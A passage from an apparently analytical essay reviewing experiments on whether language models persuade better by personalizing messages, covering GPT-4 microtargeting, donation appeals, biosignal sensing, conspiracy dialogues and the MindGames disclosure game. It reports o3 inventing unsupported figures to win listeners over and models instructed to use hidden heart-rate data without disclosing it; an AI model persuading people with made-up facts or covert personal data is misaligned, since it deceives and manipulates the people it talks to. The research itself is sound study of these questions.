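If messages written from correct profiles persuade more than messages written from false ones, the profiles' content mattered, but perhaps only because the false details did harm. A message meant for a 24-year-old Democrat might open with student debt and lose Ruth's interest. A message written from her real profile would avoid that mistake, but so would a generic one. The second step therefore requires messages from correct profiles to beat both generic messages and those from false profiles. The generic message has to be the best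 one the model can write without a profile, because a weak one would be easy to beat.

### Political messages from GPT-4

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an early test of this kind with 8,587 people in the United States. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them one message of about 200 words on one of four issues, while a control group read nothing. The correct profiles contained one to nine of the participant's facts, and the false profiles contained one to nine incorrect ones. In every condition, the prompt called GPT-4 an expert in political persuasion and told it to choose its arguments, tone and style strategically, which made the generic message a demanding comparison.

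Generic messages moved people by 6.20 points relative to the control group, correctly targeted messages by 4.83 and falsely targeted messages by 3.12. Among the three message types, only the difference between generic and falsely targeted messages was significant (P = 0.016). The published P values put the effect of a correct profile, relative to a generic message, between a loss of about 3.6 points and a gain of about 0.8. These results are consistent with a gain of 0.43 points but not with a large gain.

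On one issue, support for NATO, the content of the profile clearly mattered. Messages based on correct profiles moved people by 5.62 points, and those based on false profiles by only 0.96 (P < 0.001). But the generic message moved them by 8.37 points, so GPT-4 would have done better without the profiles. On sanctions against China, the generic message also moved people more than the correctly targeted one (11.94 points versus 7.29). GPT-4 could have ignored the profiles, so they must have changed its arguments in ways that didn't help.

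Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented these groups' beliefs inaccurately, or may have reduced a varied group to its most common opinion and written messages that readers found stereotypical. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) gives some support to the idea that models overestimate the effect of personalization. In its experiment, language models playing listeners responded more strongly to a personalized chatbot than real people did. If GPT-4 made the same error, it would have relied too heavily on its readers' profiles.

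It is less likely that the false messages did badly because readers noticed they were meant for someone else. The prompts told GPT-4 not to mention the profile facts it was given. When participants were later asked what kind of person would find the message most compelling, those who had received a correctly targeted message were only 4.4 percentage points more likely to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves than those who had received a falsely targeted one. If noticing explained the whole 1.7-point gap between correct and false profiles, those extra readers would each have had to move about 39 points further than they otherwise would. The question is a crude measure, since people can react to a poor fit without being able to report it, but weaker arguments are the simpler explanation.

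Adding more facts to a correct profile made little difference. Each one added an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and no single fact, including party, worked significantly better than the others. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that testing one model with one way of prompting it can't show that AI personalization never works.

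### Donation appeals

The donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* come closer to showing that a correct profile helps. The two studies had 658 and 642 participants in the United States. Each participant saw a page of six short social media posts asking for money for six real cancer charities. People wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one suited the participant's correct profile and one a false profile. Participants rated the posts and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written some of the posts or that any were personalized.

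A profile consisted of a person's age group, gender, political side and whether they were religious, which makes 24 possible combinations. The false profile reversed all four facts, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would get a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. The human writers and the model wrote the posts before the participants arrived, and never for an individual. Any gain from a correct profile therefore comes from knowing which group the participant belongs to.

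In the first study, 16 people with academic training in behavioral science wrote posts for all the groups. In the second, 164 ordinary Americans wrote posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 bonuses. Both studies used the same AI posts.

AI posts raised slightly more money than human posts, averaging 1.42 cents per post against 1.27 in the first study and 1.33 against 1.05 in the second. In the first study, correct profiles had no significant advantage over generic appeals, while false ones cost a charity an estimated 0.14 cents. In the second, posts for the correct profile raised 1.37 cents, generic posts 1.11 and posts for the false profile 1.10. Correct profiles beat false ones in both studies, but beat generic appeals only in the second. The researchers write that false personalization also did consistently worse than generic messages, but the difference in the second study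 was only 0.01 cents.

The table sets these results beside those for GPT-4's political messages.

| Outcome | Correct profile | Generic | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political messages, all four issues (points of opinion change) | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |
| Political messages, NATO only (points of opinion change) | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Second donation study, human and AI posts (cents per post) | 1.37 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
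| Second donation study, AI posts only (rated persuasiveness, 1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

Only the third row has the pattern that the second step requires, but it combines human and AI posts. Readers rated the AI's correctly targeted posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, while a wrong profile made its posts less persuasive. We would expect this if mismatched posts simply put people off. Mismatches were probably easy to notice, since the false profiles were opposites and all six posts appeared together.

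The researchers think personalization worked better in the second study because the human writers knew their own groups. If so, the extra donations should have gone mainly to human posts, since the AI posts hadn't changed. But the researchers found no significant evidence that the benefit of personalization depended on who wrote the post (P = 0.41 when they compared shares of each donor's total). The difference between the two studies may therefore be partly chance. Because the bonus was fixed, money given to one charity couldn't go to the others, so the figures show which posts people preferred, not how much a correct profile would add to total donations.

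### Seeming to be addressed

A message based on a correct profile might persuade better than a generic message or one based on a false profile for reasons other than its arguments. Suppose the campaign adds "As someone close to retirement, you know the value of money" to its standard message about a carbon tax. Ruth, who is 58, may feel that the writer understands her and read more carefully, while a 24-year-old would find the sentence absurd. The message with the correct profile would then be the most persuasive of the three, although all three make the same case for the tax.

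*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a similar effect, called contextualization, in which a setting meaningful to readers makes a message feel relevant and encourages them to think about it. People may even respond to the mere claim that a text is personal. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites research going back to 1949 in which people rated supposedly personalized descriptions more favorably than general ones, even when the wording was identical.

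Health researchers have isolated this effect with a method called placebo tailoring, which makes a text look personalized without changing its advice. In 2005, Webb and colleagues gave 240 adult smokers one of three booklets about quitting. One was standard, one had a few personal touches and one had many, but all three contained the same information about smoking. The more personal a booklet seemed, the more highly smokers rated it. The evidence that personalization made them readier to quit was weaker. *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment* reports that extensive personalization had a greater effect on readiness among smokers who already expected tailored advice to be useful.

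*Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* (Webb, 2005) followed this up by also varying what smokers expected of their booklets. Smokers given personalized booklets rated the content more highly, thought about it more, felt readier to quit and made more progress toward quitting than those given standard ones. Raising smokers' expectations improved all of these except progress. Expectations can also matter in medicine. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* found this in an experiment with 85 healthy adults.

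Real tailoring may still help. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* cites a review of 25 trials in which smokers given tailored self-help materials were about 31% more likely to quit than those in comparison groups. But tailored materials also look tailored, so these trials can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of its appearance, and neither can most AI experiments. A direct test would give listeners the same generic argument, tell some of them that the AI had written it from their survey answers, and compare the results with those of messages the AI really had tailored.

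The effect should be weaker when tailoring is hidden. In both the GPT-4 debates and Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, the researchers told the model not to mention what it knew about the listener, so visible personal touches probably explain little of the results. The instructions for the donation posts had no such rule, so a post could openly address religious readers. Its success with them could have come from a sense of shared identity, a possibility the researchers raise.

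### Bodily signals

People don't always welcome signs that a persuader is paying attention to them. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 participants talked with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing virtual reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations on different topics, and in each one the model argued against an opinion they held. In two conversations, the model received the measurements after each turn, with instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone to suit it and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the measurements nor these instructions. Participants learned of the sensing only after the second conversation.

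Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the model's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 on average when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, participants shifted 0.57 points further toward the model's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. They moved toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. After the announcement, ratings fell sharply, and the difference in persuasiveness ratings with and without the signals shrank to 0.33 points, which was not significant. In one of the later conversations, participants knew about the sensing but the model received no signals, which put them in much the same position as the smokers with placebo-tailored booklets. Believing that the model was adapting to them evidently didn't keep their ratings high. However, the announcement always came at the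 same point, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings.

When the model had the signals, about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't, and conversations were slightly shorter. Asking fewer questions might have made the model sound more confident, which could be persuasive whatever the listener was feeling.

The main experiment gave the model the signals and the instructions together, so it can't separate their effects. In a preliminary test, judges compared replies that GPT-4 had written with and without each. They saw adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgments when the model had both, but in only 15.1% when it had the instructions alone and 2.8% when it had the signals alone. The signals therefore affected what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that it read them correctly, and the researchers don't claim that it did.

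A false-profile version of this experiment would give the model another person's heart rate. If the replies were just as persuasive, the model would have gained from inferring some emotional state, not necessarily this listener's. We could credit the result to reading the individual only if the listener's real signals led to more persuasive replies than either another person's signals or a well-instructed model without signals. Age and party couldn't explain such a result, because pulse and pupil size change from one turn to the next.

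### Personality profiles

Some of the best-known evidence for AI personalization comes from Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that ChatGPT messages were more persuasive when they matched readers' psychological profiles. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that this advantage remained when readers knew an AI had written the message. The advantage was larger for openness (interest in new ideas and experiences) and extraversion than for other traits, and it varied between topics such as marketing and politics.

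How researchers measured persuasion also matters. Another survey, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), notes that some of the personality research asked people how effective they found a message without checking whether it changed their beliefs or behavior. In the smoking research, placebo tailoring had its clearest effect on this kind of judgment.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested personality matching with 400 people. GPT-3.5 wrote two one-line advertisements for a phone, one aimed at people high in openness and the other at people high in neuroticism, who worry easily. The researchers added two human-written advertisements with the same aims. Each participant rated one of the four and later took a personality test. Open participants gave GPT-3.5's openness advertisement 4.33 out of 5 for making them want to find out more,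 compared with 3.73 from other participants. People high in neuroticism rated its neuroticism advertisement slightly lower than others did, although that difference could be chance.

The result for openness compares different people reading the same advertisement, so it doesn't establish that matching worked. Open people may be more interested in new phones. To rule that out, the researchers would have to show that open people preferred the openness advertisement to another one by a wider margin than everyone else did. When participants saw all four advertisements together and chose a favorite, the two written for openness received 58% of the choices, which may mean that openness was a good theme for selling phones to people in general. The study also had no purely generic advertisement for comparison.

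Personality matching has more support in studies of political advertisements. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, examined AI-assisted personality matching in four studies. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, then tested popups warning readers that an advertisement targeted their personality. The matched advertisements were still more persuasive, so their advantage can't depend entirely on readers being unaware of the targeting.

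A personality score provides more information about someone's psychology than age or gender does, but a system can use it without modeling the individual. GPT-3.5 wrote its phone advertisements from the name of a trait and received no information about any participant. A trait also doesn't reveal what someone believes about the issue being argued. Two people who score equally on openness can disagree about a carbon tax and have different reasons for their views.

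### The listener's own reasons

Listeners provide the most direct information about those reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants first described the theory and the evidence they found convincing, and the model used these answers to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

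In an interview with MIT Sloan, Pennycook said the research showed that evidence matters more than the researchers had thought, as long as it relates to what people actually believe. On that view, both the facts and the tailoring are necessary. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which parts of the dialogues mattered by removing them one at a time. In the first experiment, 1,290 participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking with GPT-4.

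| Change to the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| None (the standard dialogue) | 10.9 |
| The model informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the model will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The model may not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The other comparisons were imprecise, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points. Still, they make it unlikely that the dialogues worked mainly through warmth. The model built much less rapport when it was just informing people, yet belief fell as far. If participants changed their minds because they felt understood, belief should have fallen less in that condition.

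In a second experiment, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, some participants received a single tailored message instead of a dialogue. The message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). The model could therefore produce most of the effect from what participants had written at the start, before seeing any reply to its arguments.

The model still had participants' stated beliefs when it could not use evidence. It wrote that the theory was false, then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. Addressing the participant's particular theory without evidence was not enough to produce the full effect. But no group received evidence chosen without regard to the participant's reasons, so the experiments can't show how much tailoring added to the effect of the facts. The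 analysis of the model's messages has the same limitation. Belief fell further when messages scored higher on "facts and evidence", but that score also reflected how directly the model answered the participant's own claims.

Testing a false profile would help here, provided it was close enough to the true one. Evidence about the moon landing would do little to persuade someone who believes in a plot to kill President Kennedy. A more informative test would pair two people who believe the same theory for different reasons and give each the message written for the other. If the swapped messages worked just as well as the correct ones, a good general rebuttal of each theory would be enough. For the second step to hold, the correct messages would have to persuade better than both the swapped messages and the general rebuttal.

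The shorter replies hint that the listener's reasons do matter. They had about half as many words as the standard replies and a third fewer factual claims (17.7 per conversation against 26.2), but there was no sign of a weaker effect. When researchers slowed an AI arguing about policy, it also made fewer claims, but it became less persuasive. A model with information about which evidence convinced someone may need fewer claims. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and the number of claims fell proportionally much more for the slowed AI.

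The listener's stated reasons are harder to replace with a group generalization than any other information in these experiments. Knowing someone's age and party doesn't reveal which conspiracy theory they believe, let alone that they doubt the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave. But using such a reason may take little understanding of the person. The model can answer the participant's sentence by replying that the flag had a rod along its top edge. It would need to understand the participant's beliefs better to recognize that the flag was a minor point and that distrust of the government sustained the belief.

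Participants also named a theory and explained why they found it convincing in a survey, and the model received their answers, so it didn't have to find out what they believed. Moore and colleagues similarly tell the persuader about the target in one version of their task. In ordinary conversation, a persuader would have to think of the survey's questions itself.

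## Persuasion when the listener's beliefs must be discovered

In the conspiracy dialogues and the large political experiments, a survey collected the listener's reasons before the conversation began. In MindGames, a persuasion test that Moore and colleagues introduced in 2025 and developed further in 2026, the persuader sometimes has to find out what the listener thinks without a survey.

### How the game works

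The persuader and the listener exchange messages about three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases, or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. In one scenario, the proposals concern large language models, and the attributes are safety and control, development speed, and public trust. Other scenarios deal with the Moon, ocean energy, education, and school lunches.

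The persuader knows all nine facts and has to get the listener to choose a particular proposal. The listener knows only five of them, and likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. A proposal gains a point for each change the listener would welcome and loses one for each change they would dislike. Facts the listener doesn't know count as zero, and the listener should choose the proposal with the highest total. In the original version, the persuader can send eight messages of up to 300 characters, and people playing the persuader earn a dollar for each success.

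Moore and colleagues used a program to generate games with the same structure. The listener is missing four facts and starts out favoring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If the persuader discloses a particular two of those facts, the listener switches to the persuader's proposal. But if the listener learns all four, the best choice becomes the third proposal, which the persuader doesn't want either. So the persuader has to disclose those two facts and withhold the other two.

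In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask.

### One game worked through

The following game fits these rules and is based on the researchers' example. The persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener likes all three attributes, so each increase is worth +1 and each decrease −1.

| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust |
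|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Increases (listener doesn't know) | No effect |
| B | No effect | Increases (listener doesn't know) | Increases (listener doesn't know) |
| C | Decreases (listener doesn't know) | No effect | Increases |

The next table shows how the listener's totals change with what the persuader discloses.

| Facts disclosed | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
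| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (tie) |
| C decreases safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | C (tie) |
| Both of these | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Ties go to C because the researchers programmed their automated listener to keep whichever tied proposal it had preferred first, so one useful fact is not enough.

In the revealed condition, the persuader can win with a single message stating that A speeds up development and C weakens safety. In the hidden condition, the same message would be risky, because a listener who disliked fast development would count the faster development against A.

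### How often a random persuader would win

A persuader who disclosed facts at random would win far less than a third of the time, even though there are three proposals. To estimate how often, Moore and colleagues imagine a persuader that makes *n* random picks from the nine facts, with repeats allowed. To win, it must disclose two particular facts and withhold two others. The remaining five make no difference.

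Each pick avoids the two harmful facts with probability 7/9, so all *n* picks avoid them with probability (7/9)ⁿ. If they do, every pick came from the remaining seven facts. The probability that a particular needed fact never came up is then (6/7)ⁿ. We subtract this from 1 twice, once for each needed fact. That subtracts the cases in which both are missing twice, so we add them back once, which is (5/7)ⁿ. The result is

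P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

With six picks, the formula gives its highest value, 0.221 × (1 − 0.793 + 0.133), or about 7.5%. With fewer picks the persuader tends to miss a needed fact, and with more it tends to disclose a harmful one. The researchers tested the first experiment's results against a round 10% and the later experiments' results against 7.5%.

The formula is a little strict because it counts a game as lost once the persuader discloses either harmful fact. In our game, disclosing just one of B's facts would make B tie with A, and a listener that already preferred A would still prefer it. By our calculation, a random persuader that disclosed about nine facts could win between 13% and 20% of games like this one, depending on how the remaining ties are resolved.

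### Three kinds of listener

In the first experiment, the listener was a program the researchers call a rational bot. GPT-4o sorted each message by whether it disclosed facts or asked about the listener's knowledge or values. The bot then repeated the facts, answered the questions truthfully or sent a stock reply. Only facts about the proposals could change its choice.

People replaced the bot in the second experiment. The researchers assigned them values and paid them a dollar if they made the best choice according to those values. In the third experiment, people kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey asking whether they wanted each attribute to rise or fall. Participants learned only afterwards whether they had talked with a person or a machine.

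The AI persuader was o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and that works through intermediate steps before answering. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

| Listener | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders | P for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | below 0.001 |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | below 0.001 |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.10 |
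| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 0.005 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.58 |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 0.013 |

The two conditions with the bot include about 200 games for each kind of persuader. The human results in these conditions come from 124 people who played in the 2025 study.

### Why o3 lost to the bot

Moore and colleagues also measured how many questions persuaders asked about the listener's knowledge or values, and how many facts they disclosed, on average per game.

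| Listener and condition | o3: questions | o3: facts disclosed | People: questions | People: facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, hidden | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Bot, revealed | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Assigned values, hidden | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Assigned values, revealed | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Own values, hidden | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Own values, revealed | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

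In hidden games against the bot, o3 did about as well as it would have by choosing facts at random. The formula gives a 7.4% win rate for five random facts, and o3 won 6% of games while disclosing slightly more than five. People won 29% while disclosing two or three. Disclosing that few facts at random would win at most about 7% of games, even if every tie counted as a win, so at least some of the people were choosing their facts well.

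o3 did ask questions, but asking helps only if it comes before the disclosures. In one of its lost games, o3 opened by recommending proposal A because it would speed up development and raise public trust. The bot disliked both. When o3 finally asked about the bot's values, three messages later, it had already told the bot two of A's drawbacks. It then claimed that A's effect on safety was several times larger than its other effects, which nothing in the game supported and which the bot ignored.

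The 2025 study found the same pattern in an earlier model, o1-preview. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions. In about an eighth of hidden games, it disclosed so much that the bot settled permanently on the third proposal. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models' rates stayed about the same however many messages they sent.

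The human results also need careful interpretation. People did no better when they could see the listener's knowledge and values, although this should have made the game easier. Some lost every game, while others won every game. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions and with keeping track of up to 17 pieces of information. A person may therefore lose the revealed game despite having a good theory of mind, and the same could be true of a model that loses the hidden game.

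### Why people were easier to persuade

When people replaced the bot, o3 won 51% of hidden games while asking fewer than one question every two games. It may have needed to ask less because people normally try to be helpful in conversation. Some listeners volunteered what they wanted or asked which proposal would best achieve it, which the bot never did.

But volunteered information can't explain most of o3's success. If o3 had used it to choose the right facts, those facts should also have persuaded the bot. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3's messages would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time. In the revealed games, it was 17%, compared with the 66% of people o3 actually persuaded. When listeners used their own values, o3 persuaded 66% of them across both conditions,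 but its messages would have persuaded the bot in 12% of games.

Some of the difference comes from ties. In our game, a person who learned only that A speeds up development would rate A and C equally and might choose A to please the persuader, without being worse off. The bot would keep C. In the experiment with assigned values, people made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games and an equally good one in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them than the bot's would have been. So o3 didn't win by leading people into choices that were worse, by their assigned values, than the bot's.

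The replay also reflects how persuaders behave with people. A persuader whose listener agrees after hearing one fact has no reason to disclose a second. The human persuaders' messages would have won over the bot in 2% of hidden games with assigned values, although other people won 29% of such games when they faced the bot itself. The replay shows that persuaders often succeeded without disclosing the facts the bot would have needed. It can't show that they were unable to find those facts, so we wouldn't conclude from the 2% that people can't plan around someone's beliefs.

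o3 also made things up. The game told it only the direction of each effect, but when a listener preferred a school lunch plan with more choice, o3 replied that the extra options would produce 15–20% food waste and cancel out the savings. It told someone considering ocean energy that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. Both listeners ended up choosing o3's proposal. Such details can make a proposal seem more carefully designed to almost anybody, whatever they value.

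Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded with people by flooding them with information, but their own analysis gives this little support. When they controlled for persuader and condition, the number of different facts disclosed did not significantly predict success in either experiment with people. Longer messages were associated with less success when listeners had assigned values (P = 0.012). However, the analysis counted only the game's nine facts, not invented details, so it doesn't test the kind of information density that seemed to matter in the large political experiments.

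### Whether o3 failed at mindreading

Moore and colleagues conclude that a persuader can be effective without having a planning theory of mind. They reason that the hidden game against the bot requires a persuader to find out what someone thinks and plan how to change it. o3 did no better than chance in this game, yet it persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal theory of mind, while o3 relies on associations.

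This seems partly right. A persuader can convince about half the people it talks to even if it rarely asks what they want and presents facts that would seldom move a listener who cared only about those facts. That counts against the four-step argument's use of persuasive success as evidence of mindreading.

It is harder to show that o3 lacks planning theory of mind. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 might instead have trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of who knows what. The bot's unhelpfulness may also put o3 at a disadvantage, because language models learn mostly from conversations in which people cooperate. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's sorting of 74 messages against a human's, GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 messages that disclosed facts. In the first experiment, the bot would not have registered a fact that GPT-4o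 missed.

A more serious problem is that a simple rule wins every game. The rule is to disclose every fact that, given the listener's likes and dislikes, helps the persuader's proposal or hurts a rival, and nothing else. In our game, this means disclosing that A increases speed and that C decreases safety, and saying nothing about B. The rule always works because the researchers built each game so that some set of disclosures makes the persuader's proposal the best one. Compared with that set, the rule gives the proposal a total at least as high and each rival a total at least as low, so the proposal still wins. Repeating a fact the listener already knows does no harm.

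To follow the rule, a persuader needs to know what the listener values but not what the listener knows. A persuader in the hidden condition could therefore win every game by asking "Which of these attributes do you like and dislike?" and then following the rule. The persuader doesn't need to ask what the listener knows, although Moore and colleagues write that it does. Doing well in the hidden condition is therefore weaker evidence of planning theory of mind than they suppose. They concede that beating the chance rate doesn't rule out simple rules of this kind.

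When o3 could see the listener's values, it won 65% of games, so it could often use them to choose the right facts. When the values were hidden, its main failure was not asking about them before it started arguing.

The 2025 study tested several ways of encouraging models to ask. The researchers gave o1-preview a hint that it could ask about the listener's preferences, but they report that prompting models to ask questions did not improve their performance. Showing it an example of a perfectly played game raised its success rate in the hidden condition from about 20% to 60%. When the researchers replaced free conversation with a fixed set of moves, which included asking about values and disclosing facts, it won 80% of games, about as many as in the revealed condition. Each version contained only 20 games, and nobody has reported the same tests for o3, but the results suggest that o1-preview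 had most of the skills it needed and didn't combine them without help.

Other models had problems besides failing to ask questions. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only when it had the fixed set of moves. GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in all of the altered versions, in some cases in every game, but did no better. They had also won no more than 20% of revealed games, so they probably couldn't make good use of the answers.

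Moore and colleagues argue that asking the right questions is essential to theory of mind, because it shows that the persuader has an accurate model of the other person. This is plausible, since a persuader that understood that listeners want different things would have a reason to find out what this one wants before recommending anything. But the same skill is useful where no minds are involved. In one version of the game, the researchers removed all mental language and told the model that it needed an automated screening system to approve an experiment with rare metals. The model still had to find out what the system was set to favor before giving it information. An engineer testing an unfamiliar machine does much the same, so a failure to ask could reflect a general weakness in gathering information.

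Whether o3's success in the revealed condition counts as mindreading depends on how mindreading is defined. The researchers attributed the values to the listener, and o3 only had to use them. o3 did some mindreading if the term includes using someone's desires to predict what would change their choice. A stricter definition would require working out those desires from what the person says or does, which the revealed condition doesn't test. Moore and colleagues favor a third interpretation, in which o3 just looked for matches between the listener's preferences and the available facts. The rule above does the same matching, and the results don't show that o3 did more.

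### What the listener's values added

In the revealed condition, the persuader learns what this listener knows and wants. This is belief-level information, unlike most of the profiles in earlier experiments, and it doesn't include age, gender or party. When the listener was the bot, those values were random. When o3 used this information to win, it can't have been relying on demographic stereotypes. The result is a clear case of the individual policy, in which the message depends on what a particular listener thinks, but it doesn't show how the model represented the listener.

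The experiments with people also tested whether seeing the listener's knowledge and values made persuaders more successful. When listeners had assigned values, this information raised o3's success rate from 51% to 66%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.26). When listeners had their own values, it raised the rate from 43% to 94% (P = 0.005). Human persuaders gained almost nothing with assigned values and 17 points with listeners' own values, though the 17-point gain was not quite significant.

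The rise of 51 percentage points isn't directly comparable to the average gain of 0.43 points in the large political experiments, because a listener in MindGames picks one of three unfamiliar proposals instead of rating an opinion on a scale. The game also makes choosing the right facts unusually important, because there are only nine and disclosing too many can backfire. The persuader therefore can't cover every listener's concerns by making 25 different points.

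But the rise is also based on very few games. The researchers kept only the games in which the listener's first choice, made before any messages, was the best one by the listener's values. Otherwise, some listeners might already have favored the persuader's proposal. This restriction removed half of the completed games with assigned values and 61% of those in which people used their own. For o3, that left 23 hidden games and 18 revealed ones in the last experiment, so its 94% is 17 wins out of 18. Treating the games as independent, we calculate a 95% interval of about 74% to 99%. The true uncertainty is larger because a listener could play several games.

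When the researchers restored the excluded games, the gain from seeing listeners' values was no longer significant (P = 0.13). o3's gain had also been significantly larger than the human persuaders' (P = 0.043), but that difference was not significant after correction for testing several hypotheses, or with the excluded games restored. The survey answers may not have captured people's values well. If so, the restriction removed listeners whose choices fit values the survey had missed.

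o3's lead over human persuaders in the revealed condition is more secure. It remained significant with the excluded games restored, in both experiments with people. In the hidden condition with listeners' own values, restoring those games turned a small lead for o3 into a significant one (P = 0.007). So there is fairly good evidence that o3 persuaded people better than other people did, and much weaker evidence that knowing what they valued was the reason.

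### Later models and beliefs induced by action

Neither MindGames paper tested a model newer than o3, and o3 wasn't better at this game than its predecessor, o1-preview. Against the same bot, o1-preview won 78% of revealed games and o3 won 65%. o1-preview also won more hidden games. Results from one model generation therefore don't predict the next very well.

The closest evidence on later models comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can give characters particular beliefs by acting instead of talking. The paper reversed the false-belief task by asking the model to arrange events so that Sally ends up with a false belief, instead of asking where Sally will look for her toy.

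In one example, the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she can't see it. Harder tasks involve one character's beliefs about another's beliefs, or require up to three such goals at once. The 600 tasks are set in places such as a hospital, a hotel and a military base.

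For each task, the researchers also wrote a version in the usual style, in which the model reads a story and answers questions about what the characters believe. The table gives the share of the 440 false-belief tasks that each subject completed, calculated from the researchers' published results. People did only the first version. (Two older Claude models completed almost none of these tasks by acting.)

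| | By acting | By answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions but worst of the five models at acting. This supports the complaint by Moore and colleagues that questions about stories are a poor test of whether a model can use a theory of mind. GPT-5 had no such gap. It completed 74 tasks by acting despite getting at least one matching question wrong for each.

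GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform people, but the comparison has limits. The 40 participants, recruited through Prolific, had to pass two practice tasks and used a visual interface in which they dragged characters between rooms. The researchers added this interface after people did unexpectedly badly with a text version like the one the models used. GPT-5's success also varied more across settings than people's did. The settings differed only in details such as the objects and rooms, so this variation suggests that GPT-5 relied partly on the wording.

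These results are evidence against the claim that language models in general can't plan a series of steps around what someone else believes, though that inability could still explain o3's failure. If the claim were true, GPT-5 should have failed most of these tasks. Slater and colleagues did find that GPT-5 completed fewer tasks as the number of goals increased.

But GPT-5 didn't have to discover anything about the characters. They went wherever the model sent them, believed whatever they had last seen, and had no values that affected the outcome. The tasks resemble the revealed condition of MindGames in this respect, and o3 was already much better than people in that condition. A model could also complete many of the tasks by using the rule that people believe what they last saw. Slater and colleagues say that shortcuts may explain their results, and that the results don't show whether models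 and people use similar processes.

The obvious next experiment is to run the hidden condition with newer models, ideally alongside a version in which the bot states its likes and dislikes without being asked. A model that won only the second version would be able to use a listener's values but wouldn't look for them, whereas one that lost both would have trouble using them in conversation at all.

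## What models represent about the person they are talking to

Researchers can't tell from the messages o3 sent in MindGames whether it represented the listener's values or only matched facts to them. With access to a model's internals, they can look for such a representation directly and test whether the model uses it.

### How a linear probe works

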